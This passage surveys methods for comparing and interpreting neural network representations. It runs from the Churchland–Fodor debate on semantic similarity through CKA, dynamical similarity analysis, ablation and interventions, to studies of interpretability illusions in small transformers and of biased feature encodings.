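Churchland called the method a decisive answer to the objection. Fodor and Lepore (1999) replied in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* that he had confused semantic space, whose axes are properties such as nose width in a space of faces, with neural space, whose axes are neurons. In their view, Laakso and Cottrell had at best shown how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states. Fodor and Lepore compared this to asking how tubes and transistors can both be amplifiers, which has nothing in particular to do with meaning. Churchland still needed an argument that states with matching positions also have matching contents.

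One of their examples compares two people's concepts of a rock. The first person places a rock on three scales, from hard to soft, black to white, and heavy to light. The second person places it at the same position on those scales but also has a scale for animacy, and considers rocks more animate than turtles. The first person's space fits inside the second's, yet their concepts of a rock are hardly similar. This is an objection to Churchland's suggestion of fitting one space inside another, but a weaker objection to correlating distances, because if animacy had its own axis, it would change the distance between "rock" and "turtle" and normally lower the correlation.

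Shea defends a modified version of Churchland's view, in which clusters carry content and single units do not, so networks with different numbers of units can have states with the same content. If two networks have learned to give the same outputs for the same samples, and their clusters have the same arrangement, Shea sees no basis for assigning different contents to them. But two networks could also have clusters with the same contents in different arrangements, and would then score badly for similarity. For Shea, what a cluster represents depends on which properties of the samples matter for the task, as well as on distances. Churchland had also added causal relations to the environment to his account by 1998.

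The problem of differing beliefs remains. One person may know how far Nebraska is from Guadalajara, while another has never heard of Guadalajara. Fodor and Lepore ask how much such differences can accumulate before the two people no longer have similar concepts of Nebraska. A correlation measures the difference but does not determine how large it must be for the contents to stop being similar.

### Similarity matrices and centred kernel alignment

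Neuroscientists use much the same procedure, under the name representational similarity analysis, to compare brains with one another and with artificial networks. MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, describes the first step, which is to compare the response patterns for each pair of stimuli and enter the results in a dissimilarity matrix. The second step is to correlate the matrices of two systems. Three networks and three colours are enough to show how this works:

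| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | (0, 0) | (2, 5, 1) | (4, 0) |
| **Orange** | (0, 3) | (8, 5, 1) | (0, 3) |
| **Blue** | (4, 0) | (2, 5, 9) | (0, 0) |
| **Distance red–orange** | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| **Distance red–blue** | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| **Distance orange–blue** | 5 | 10 | 3 |
| **Correlation with A's distances** | 1 | 1 | −1 |

B has an extra unit and larger activations, but its distances are exactly twice A's. C has the same three points as A, with red and blue exchanged, and its correlation with A is −1. The score therefore depends on knowing which vector belongs to which input. It also needs many inputs. Three distances have only six possible orders, so two unrelated networks would agree on the order one time in six.

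Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which uses dot products in place of distances. Let X be a table of one network's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, after subtracting each unit's mean. Let Y be the same table for the other network. The linear version is

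CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. Equivalently, one can calculate the dot product of the centred vectors for every pair of inputs and put the results in a matrix for each network. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between these two matrices. It ranges from 0 to 1.

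CKA is 1 for A and B, and 96.4/181.8 = 0.53 for A and C, even though the distances in A and C have a correlation of −1. Scores from different measures are therefore not comparable, and a CKA of 0.5 computed on only a few inputs is not evidence of similarity.

CKA does not change if you shift, rotate or mirror a network's vectors, reorder its units, or multiply all its activations by the same number, but it does change if you rescale a single unit. Multiplying A's first unit by 4 lowers its CKA with the original from 1 to 0.92, even though dividing that unit's outgoing weights by 4 would keep a ReLU network's outputs the same.

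Some older measures avoid this by disregarding every invertible linear transformation, including stretching and shearing. Kornblith and colleagues argue against doing so. Together with a shift, such a transformation can turn any triangle into any other, so these measures would rate A and C as identical. More generally, they proved that a measure of this kind gives every network the same score when the activations vary in as many independent ways as there are inputs, which requires at least as many units as inputs. Stretching also affects how a network learns, so two networks that differ by a stretch are not equivalent during training.

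CKA could match corresponding layers of networks that had different starting weights or widths, where earlier measures failed. Kornblith and colleagues also found that wider networks learned more similar representations, and that networks trained on different datasets resembled each other in their early layers but not their later ones.

### Thousands of recurrent networks

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, asked whether networks that learn the same task work the same way. The three tasks were the three-bit memory, the sine wave with an adjustable frequency, and adding up whichever of two noisy signals a cue indicated. For each task they planned 2,880 networks, from 96 designs with 30 random starts each. The designs combined four architectures, two activation functions, three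 sizes and four strengths of a penalty on large weights.

They first compared the geometry of the hidden states. Their main measure, SVCCA, keeps the principal components that hold about 95% of the variance, then finds the linear combinations that correlate best between two networks. On all three tasks, the networks grouped by architecture and activation function, and CKA gave similar groups.

On the adding task, trained ReLU networks scored as more similar to untrained ReLU networks than to trained networks with the other activation function, tanh, which keeps activations between −1 and 1. The scores reflected the shape of the activation function more than the effect of learning. Similarity scores can therefore mislead, and they need an untrained control as much as clusters do.

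For the memory task, Maheswaranathan and colleagues then searched for each network's fixed points numerically, started the network just beside each one 100 times, and recorded where it went. This gave a table of the probabilities of moving from any fixed point to any other. Two networks that switch between memories along the same routes have similar tables, even if their state spaces have different shapes. The networks were much more alike by this measure, and architecture made little difference. Nearly all had eight attractors with saddles between them, as in Sussillo and Barak's network.

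The sine-wave networks also shared the solution that Sussillo and Barak had found, a spiral around one fixed point per input level. On the adding task, every architecture produced an approximate line attractor. The simplest architecture stored the total along one direction with an eigenvalue of 1, while gated architectures such as the LSTM had many more eigenvalues near 1 and spread the total over several directions. The arrangement of the fixed points still differed between ReLU and tanh networks.

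The agreement on the memory task is somewhat less surprising than it first appears, because the task itself requires eight attractors. The shared saddles are better evidence of similar internal structure. The comparison also required equal numbers of fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded the networks that didn't have the most common number, which were less than 10% of the total. Networks with unusual solutions were particularly likely to be discarded. A table of transitions also leaves out a lot of detail, so networks will look more alike in it than in a full record of their activations.

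### Comparing motion

Matching fixed points one by one is laborious and fails when their numbers differ. In 2023 Mitchell Ostrow and colleagues introduced dynamical similarity analysis, which compares how the states of two networks move without locating any fixed points. *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) gives the procedure. For each network, the analyst estimates a matrix that turns the state at one time step into the state at the next. If A₁ and A₂ are the matrices of the two networks, the distance between them is

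d = min ‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖,

where the minimum is over all rotations and reflections C. The analyst in effect turns one state space until its motion matches the other's as closely as possible. One matrix can only describe linear motion exactly, but it can approximate nonlinear motion if the state includes extra coordinates, such as the activations at earlier steps.

Suppose the states of two networks visit the same five points, evenly spaced on a circle. The first network moves 72 degrees at each step, to the neighbouring point, and the second moves 144 degrees, skipping one point. Plots of the points would look identical for the two networks, but d is 1.66. If the second network instead moved 72 degrees in the opposite direction, d would be 0, because a reflection turns one motion into the other.

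This formula does not fully separate motion from shape. If the second network follows an ellipse twice as long as it is wide, with the same timing as the first network on its circle, d is 1.06. Rescaling the coordinates to equal variance before estimating the matrices turns the ellipse into a circle and reduces d to 0. Two systems are conjugate if a reversible change of coordinates, which may include stretching and bending, turns the motion of one into that of the other. *Beyond DSA* (2026) proposes a comparison based on conjugacy.

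*Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* applied dynamical similarity analysis to networks that had all learned the same arithmetic task. The networks reached a range of solutions, and only some used a phase code, in which the timing of an oscillation carries the information. Networks trained on the same task therefore do not always share a solution, although they did for the three earlier tasks.

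### From function to geometry and back

Researchers often assume that two systems with similar geometry compute the same thing, or that two systems that compute the same thing have similar geometry. Braun and colleagues tested both assumptions on linear networks, for which they could describe every solution to a task exactly. They varied the weights at random while keeping performance on the task perfect. For unconstrained solutions, the correlation between two networks' similarity matrices fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the networks computed the same function. It stayed constant when they compared only solutions with the smallest possible weights, or only those that best withstood noise in the weights. But a solution with the smallest weights did not fully match one that best withstood noise, even when both computed the same function.

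Another common test uses linear regression to predict one network's activations from another's. Braun and colleagues found that its success depended mainly on which kinds of solution they compared, and much less on whether the two networks computed the same function.

Nonlinear networks can also differ in their internal activations while giving the same outputs. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. They then changed its weights until the activations for 1,024 of the images, displayed together, formed a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before.

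Conversely, two networks with identical hidden vectors can give opposite outputs. This happens if we copy a network and reverse the sign of its output weights. Every measure of similarity between the hidden vectors is then perfect, but the difference is obvious from the outputs. It is harder to notice when two networks give the same answers for different reasons.

Different systems can have the same representational geometry, so a high similarity score does not establish a shared mechanism. Suppose one network sorts fruit by shape and another by colour, and the test set consists of two red apples and two yellow bananas. Each network gives one activation to the apples and another to the bananas, so the distances between activations in one network have a correlation of 1 with those in the other. If we replace one red apple with a yellow one, the first network still groups it with the other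 apple, but the second groups it with the bananas, and the correlation drops to 0. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that mistaking similar geometry for a shared mechanism could explain why comparisons of deep networks with primate vision have produced contradictory findings.

This is a concrete example of Fodor and Lepore's complaint, since the same distances correspond to "apple" in one network and "red" in the other. A possible remedy is to choose inputs in which the properties occur separately. This is difficult with natural photographs, because an analyst may not know which properties occur together.

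### Hard tasks and minimal networks

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue that the choice of measure matters little if the task is hard enough. They call two layers weakly aligned if a linear map plus a shift turns one layer's summed inputs into the other's, and strongly aligned if their units match one to one, apart from scale. Weak alignment normally allows any rotation, so it doesn't show whether individual units match.

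Yamins and Nayebi proved that weak alignment in two neighbouring layers forces strong alignment in the earlier one, for all the units the task uses. This is because a ReLU's output bends where its summed input crosses zero. A linear map can stretch or rotate a layer's activations, but it cannot remove a bend or move it to different inputs. So the next layers of the two networks can match only if the second network has a unit that switches on at the same boundary. A unit counts as used if some inputs fall on each side of its boundary and its outgoing weights are not all zero.

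The guaranteed share of matching units is m/d, where m is the fewest used units with which a network can solve the task and d is the number of units in the layer. If a task requires 60 units, at least 60% of the units in a layer of 100 match, but only 6% are guaranteed to match in a layer of 1,000. A second theorem shows that if two networks are minimal solutions to a sufficiently hard task and are weakly aligned at their last layer, the alignment extends back through all the earlier layers.

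Yamins and Nayebi conclude that artificial networks and brains probably had to converge on similar solutions. They acknowledge that untrained networks often predict brain recordings well above chance, though usually less well than trained ones. Some of the resemblance therefore does not depend on learning the task.

The theorems are consistent with the elephant example. Linear networks have no nonlinearities, so they can compute the same function with rotated hidden vectors, and the digit network had far more units than it needed. Most large networks also have spare units, which makes the guarantee weak for them. Yet Kornblith and colleagues found that wider networks were more alike, although they have more ways to differ. The similarity must then come partly from the training procedure, which does not select at random among the available solutions. Braun and colleagues point to research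 suggesting that gradient-based training favours certain solutions, and their digit network developed hidden vectors that reflected the task when its initial weights were small.

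## Whether the network uses the structure that was found

A structure can be present in a network's activations, and even recur in other networks, without affecting any output. Philosophers ran into this problem around 1990, when they disagreed about whether anything inside a trained network could play the role of a belief. The clusters found by cluster analysis were a candidate, but a cluster diagram only describes the activations. To find out whether the network uses the clusters, researchers have to change the activations and observe the output.

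### Beliefs without separate parts

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, started from the way people ordinarily explain behaviour. We assume that a person can lose a single belief, so we might say that Henry woke from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys were in the refrigerator. We also assume that one belief can lead to a conclusion while another plays no part. Suppose a butler claims to have spent the night at the village hotel and returned on the morning train. Inspector Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed and that the train no longer runs. If Clouseau concludes that the butler is lying, he may have used either belief or both, and we assume that there is a fact about which he used.

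They compared this picture with a small network that judged 16 statements, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. After training, its output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. It also correctly accepted "Cats have legs", which was not among the training statements. Network B learned the same 16 statements plus "Fish have eggs". In a list of sentences, this would add one entry. The two networks instead differed in many places, and no part of B corresponded to the new statement. Ramsey and colleagues argued as follows:

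1. According to common sense, it generally makes sense to ask whether a particular belief caused a particular conclusion or action.
2. In a distributed network, each weight helps to store many statements, and many weights and units take part in every answer.
3. No part of the network therefore stands for one statement alone.
4. So it makes no sense to ask whether a particular stored statement caused a particular answer.
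5. If human memory works like this, beliefs as common sense understands them do not exist.

They did not claim that human memory works like this. They also conceded that discovering a hidden code with a separate state for each statement would seriously undermine their argument.

Clark replied that cluster analysis can reveal belief-like states at a higher level of description. In outline, with NETtalk as the example:

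1. Networks with completely different weights can have the same clusters, as the three NETtalk networks did.
2. Such networks have something in common that a list of their weights does not show.
3. A science can explain events by states that do not correspond to separate parts at a lower level.
4. The lack of separate parts among the weights therefore does not show that a network has no belief-like states.

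This answers the complaint that the networks storing "Dogs have fur" have nothing in common and form only what Ramsey and colleagues called "a chaotically disjunctive set". In *Dealing in Futures*, Clark imagines a network in which a region of activation space represents the fact that a mouse is eating sesame seeds, and asks in what sense the network would lack an inner item corresponding to the belief. But he doubts that single networks have regions for such familiar contents, and thinks everyday beliefs may correspond only to global properties of a system of many networks.

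Ramsey and colleagues had already considered activation vectors as candidates for beliefs. For "Dogs have fur", the hidden units of Network A had the values 21, 75, 73 and 12 (apparently percentages). But a network has only one activation vector at a time, whereas a person can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it. The network's disposition to produce the vector does last, but it depends on the same weights as all the network's other dispositions, so Ramsey and colleagues saw no way for one to be active while another is not.

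That is a serious difficulty for a theory of belief, but an analyst usually wants to know what happens while the network processes an input, and a passing state is enough for this. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, raised a more relevant objection. It can still make sense to call a stored statement a cause when the network has no separate part for it, unless only separate parts can be causes, and Ramsey and colleagues did not argue for that. Egan gives the example of the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which causes the disease even though the complex chemical structure that realises it probably has no special place in the laws of biochemistry.

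Forster and Saidel's *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* (1994) offered a counterexample, which Egan describes as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation. One can still ask whether the parts that act separately in such a network are truly distributed. Ramsey's entry *Eliminative Materialism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents their reply as the claim that sophisticated analysis can pick out causally relevant pieces of stored information. Whether a network uses the structure found in it is therefore partly an empirical question.

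### Can a cluster cause anything?

Clark proposed testing whether a belief caused an action by asking whether the person would have acted without it. Stich illustrates this test in *Do True Believers Exist?* with someone who sees a car crash and dials 999. The person would not have called without believing that there had been a crash, but would still have called without believing that cats have fur.

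Stich objects that Clark's test fails when a second belief could have led to the same conclusion. Suppose Clouseau reached his conclusion because of the train. Had he not known about the train, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. The test would then wrongly rule out the belief about the train as a cause.

According to Stich's review of *Associative Engines*, Clark gave up the idea in that book that common sense requires beliefs to be "straightforwardly causally potent". According to Green, Clark compared explanations by belief to the statement that a match lit because someone struck it. The statement implies that the match would not have lit otherwise, but it does not describe the chemistry of combustion.

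Clusters can explain outputs in a similar way if the outputs depend only on which cluster the current point is in. The output then changes when the point moves to another cluster, but not when it moves within its own. The cluster itself does not act on the output units, because it is a set of points and they receive only the activations at the current point.

The same clusters can explain one output of a network but not another. In the four-word example, "cat" (0.9, 0.1) and "dog" (0.8, 0.2) formed one cluster, and "eat" (0.2, 0.9) and "see" (0.1, 0.7) the other. An output unit with weights of 10 and −10 and no threshold gives nearly 1 for both nouns and nearly 0 for both verbs, so the clusters explain its output. They do not explain the output of the earlier unit that separated "eat" from "see", because those two words are in the same cluster.

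Philosophers apply a comparable standard to whole computations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) explains that some once thought a physical system implemented a computation if its states merely went through a matching sequence. Critics objected that this made implementation trivial, and David Chalmers responded by requiring that the causal relations among the system's parts also match those in the description of the computation. An analyst can check this in a trained network by experiment.

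### Removing units and directions

The simplest experiment is ablation, in which the analyst removes a unit by fixing its activation at 0 or at its average. To remove a direction v of length 1, one subtracts the activation vector's component along it:

h′ = h − (h · v)v.

In the four-word example, removing the direction (1, −1) replaces each word's two activations with their mean. "Cat" and "dog" both become (0.5, 0.5), "eat" becomes (0.55, 0.55) and "see" becomes (0.4, 0.4). The output unit that separated nouns from verbs now gives 0.5 for every word, so it depended on this direction. The other output unit responds only to the sum of the activations, which has not changed, so its outputs stay the same.

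If ablation leaves the output intact, the network may still have been using what the analyst removed. Suppose two hidden units are both 1 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones, and an output unit adds 10 times each activation and subtracts 5. For a plural subject:

| Hidden units removed | Sum at the output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | 15 | 1.00 |
| either one | 5 | 0.99 |
| both | −5 | 0.01 |

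An analyst who removed the units one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. This is Stich's problem with the hotel and the train, and it is likely in networks with spare units, such as Bullinaria's. The analyst can test for it by removing units in groups, or by removing a whole group and restoring one unit at a time.

If removing a unit damages the output, that does not prove the unit stored the relevant information either. Suppose one hidden unit is 1 for every sentence, and another is 1 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones. The output unit again has a weight of 10 from each, but a threshold of 15. It gives 0.99 for plural subjects and 0.01 for singular ones. If the analyst sets the constant unit to 0, the output for plural subjects also falls to 0.01, even though that unit carries no information about the sentence, because the network never had to work without it.

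Fixing the unit at its average of 1 avoids this mistake, and Arora and colleagues used averages when they removed neurons from Llama. But averages can also create unusual states. A unit that is always either 0 or 1 may have an average of 0.5, a value it never takes. Similarly, if the seven days of the week lie on a circle, their average is near the centre, where there is no day. So before interpreting the damage, an analyst should check whether the altered activations resemble any that the network normally produces.

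### Moving an activation to another cluster

Ablation can show that a distinction matters, but it usually doesn't let us predict what the network will do without it. If the network uses the clusters, moving an activation vector from one cluster to another should shift the output towards the new cluster's symbols, as happened in X's experiment with small transformers. General damage to the network could lower accuracy, but it is unlikely to cause this particular shift.

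A successful move does not show that the cluster's label is correct. If the plural subjects in the sample also tend to occur in longer sentences, moving a vector from the singular to the plural cluster also changes what it encodes about length, so the analyst would have to compare sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. If the move has no effect, the output may not depend on the difference between the clusters, or the network may hold the same information in another layer or at another word.

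Researchers can make the change more specific by exchanging only the vector's component along one direction or within a small set of directions. This can create combinations of activations that no input produces. Suppose unit A is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but has an outgoing weight of 0. Unit B has a large outgoing weight but is 0 for every input. The singular vector is then (−1, 0) and the plural one is (1, 0), and neither unit passes information about number to the output. If the analyst replaces the singular vector's component along (1, 1) with the plural vector's, the result is (0, 1). Unit B is now active, and the output changes as it would if the network used this direction to encode number.

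In 2023 Makelov and colleagues warned that methods of this type can produce "interpretability illusions". Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet the definition of an illusion, so a search for illusions may reject good explanations. They attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the method, but agreed that the examples had advanced the field. The dispute concerns how often such cases arise and how to recognise them. In the example with A and B, noticing that B never varies on ordinary inputs would be enough.

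### Replacing activations with a simpler description

If a set of clusters contains everything the network uses, we should be able to replace each activation vector with the centre of its cluster and get the same outputs. In the four-word example, the centres are (0.85, 0.15) for the nouns and (0.15, 0.8) for the verbs. The table compares the outputs before and after the replacement:

| Word | Noun unit, before | Noun unit, after | Other unit, before | Other unit, after |
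|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| dog | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| eat | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| see | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The clusters pass the test for the noun unit but fail it for the other unit. A failure means either that the discarded detail mattered or that the centres are too unlike normal activations. A pass means that the detail did not matter for the inputs tested, but it may still matter for others, which is a serious limitation.

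In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on 200,000 sequences of correctly nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. After "([]{}", for example, a closing bracket has to be ")".

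The transformers had two layers with one attention head each. The first layer apparently computed each position's nesting depth, and the second used this depth to find the matching bracket. An attention head gives each position a query vector and a key vector, and takes most of its information from the positions whose keys have the largest dot product with the current query. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's queries and keys either by replacing each one with the nearest k-means centre or by keeping only its components along a few singular vectors, which are closely related to principal components. They calculated the centres and singular vectors from 1,000 training sequences.

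With only four dimensions, the simplified model made the same predictions as the original almost 100% of the time on test sequences whose nesting patterns had occurred in training. On new patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Clustering produced a similar gap between familiar and new patterns. An analyst who had tested only familiar patterns would have concluded that four dimensions were enough for the second layer.

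The original network's accuracy also fell, to about 75%, on sequences nested more than ten deep. A version with eight dimensions did worse, failing at depths of 11 and 12 in cases that the original got right. The simplified version kept coarse distinctions, such as whether the depth was odd or even, but lost finer ones.

Centres calculated from training sequences cannot include one for a depth that never occurred in training, and Friedman and colleagues accept that a wider sample might reduce the gap. But a gap also appeared with a simplification that does not depend on any data. It gives all the attention to the single best-matching position instead of spreading some of it over others. This version behaved like the original on every test except the one with deeper nesting, where it was slightly *more* accurate, so a simplified model can make a network look better than it is. The original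 sometimes gave the right bracket the most attention but gave too much to others as well.

### The same test on computer code

Friedman and colleagues then studied language models that predict the next character of a computer program. Each model had four layers with four attention heads per layer. They trained the models on Java functions with brackets nested up to three deep. The test data included Java functions with deeper nesting, as well as functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go, three languages absent from the training data.

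Friedman and colleagues simplified one attention head at a time by reducing its queries and keys from 64 dimensions to fewer. They then counted how often the simplified model's predictions matched the original's, using only the characters that the original predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently higher for Java than for the unfamiliar languages, and the difference was statistically significant. Deeper nesting in Java made no noticeable difference. They suggest that in code written by people, other clues in the surrounding text help to predict a bracket.

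The gap also depended on what the model had to predict. It was small for spaces and Java's reserved words, which can often be predicted from nearby text, and larger for closing brackets and names that had occurred earlier in the function. Simplifying one head to 16 dimensions reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in an unfamiliar language. This head appeared to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and helps the model copy what came next. To help copy a new name, the head must match the text precisely, so it presumably needs the dimensions that the simplification removes.

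The models were small, and the experiments changed only one component at a time. Friedman and colleagues expect that simplifying a whole circuit at once might cause larger differences. They also draw a parallel with early studies of the retina, which used simple bars and grids as stimuli. Those studies could not have revealed the function of retinal neurons that respond only to an object moving differently from its background.

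### Important features with little variance

A wider choice of data would not help if the network encoded an important feature only weakly. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to compute several features of the same input. Even after a network had learned all of them, some influenced its activations much more than others. A feature's influence depended on its complexity, when the network learned it, how common it was in the data and where it came in the output sequence.

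Suppose, for example, that a network computes two features, each either present or absent. It encodes the easy one as 3 or −3 on one hidden unit and the hard one as 0.5 or −0.5 on another. The output weights are 1 and 6, so each feature contributes 3 or −3 to its own output, and the network computes both equally well. But if all four combinations are equally common, the easy feature accounts for 97% of the variance in the hidden units. Keeping only the first principal component would therefore remove the hard feature, just as it removed the difference between "eat" and "see".

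The same problem affects comparisons between networks. If a second network encodes the easy feature in the same way but cannot compute the hard one, its distances between the four combinations still have a correlation of more than 0.999 with those of the first network, which computes both features.

In *Representation biases* (2025), Lampinen and colleagues looked for the cause. Networks tend to learn simple features first, and features learned first tend to dominate. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the order of learning did not fully explain it. The researchers point out that all the natural ways to encode a linear feature are equivalent up to a linear transformation, whereas a nonlinear feature can have several encodings that are not. One of the hard features in the 2024 study is naturally computed from the sum of four binary values, so the network may contain that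 sum, which ranges from 0 to 4, as an intermediate step.

Other researchers have observed similar biases in larger models with more natural training data. An intervention can correct a ranking of features by variance because, in the small example, removing the hard feature would ruin one of the two outputs. But interventions can also favour simple features. Lampinen and colleagues warn that even if changing a linear feature changes the output, a nonlinear feature may still have contributed to the original output before the intervention overrode its effect.

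### Descriptions as a source of hypotheses

Descriptive analysis is useful because an intervention needs a target. Friedman and colleagues' bracket models had 32 activations at each position, which gives more than four billion sets of units to remove, and there are infinitely many directions. Nobody can test them all, but a plot or a cluster tree can suggest where to begin.

The bracket models also show that a description can be informative even if it can't replace the network. In plots of the second layer's queries and keys, odd and even depths had opposite signs on the third component. If the model separates odd from even depths more clearly than it separates, for example, a depth of 4 from a depth of 6, it should tend to confuse brackets two levels apart. When the original model made mistakes at the shallower depths, it did attend to brackets two levels too high or too low. The plots thus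 helped to explain the full model's errors, although a model reduced to a few such components failed on new data.

A fixed-point analysis can supply hypotheses in the same way. For example, Sussillo and Barak used graded pulses in the three-bit memory to test the role of a saddle that their search had found.
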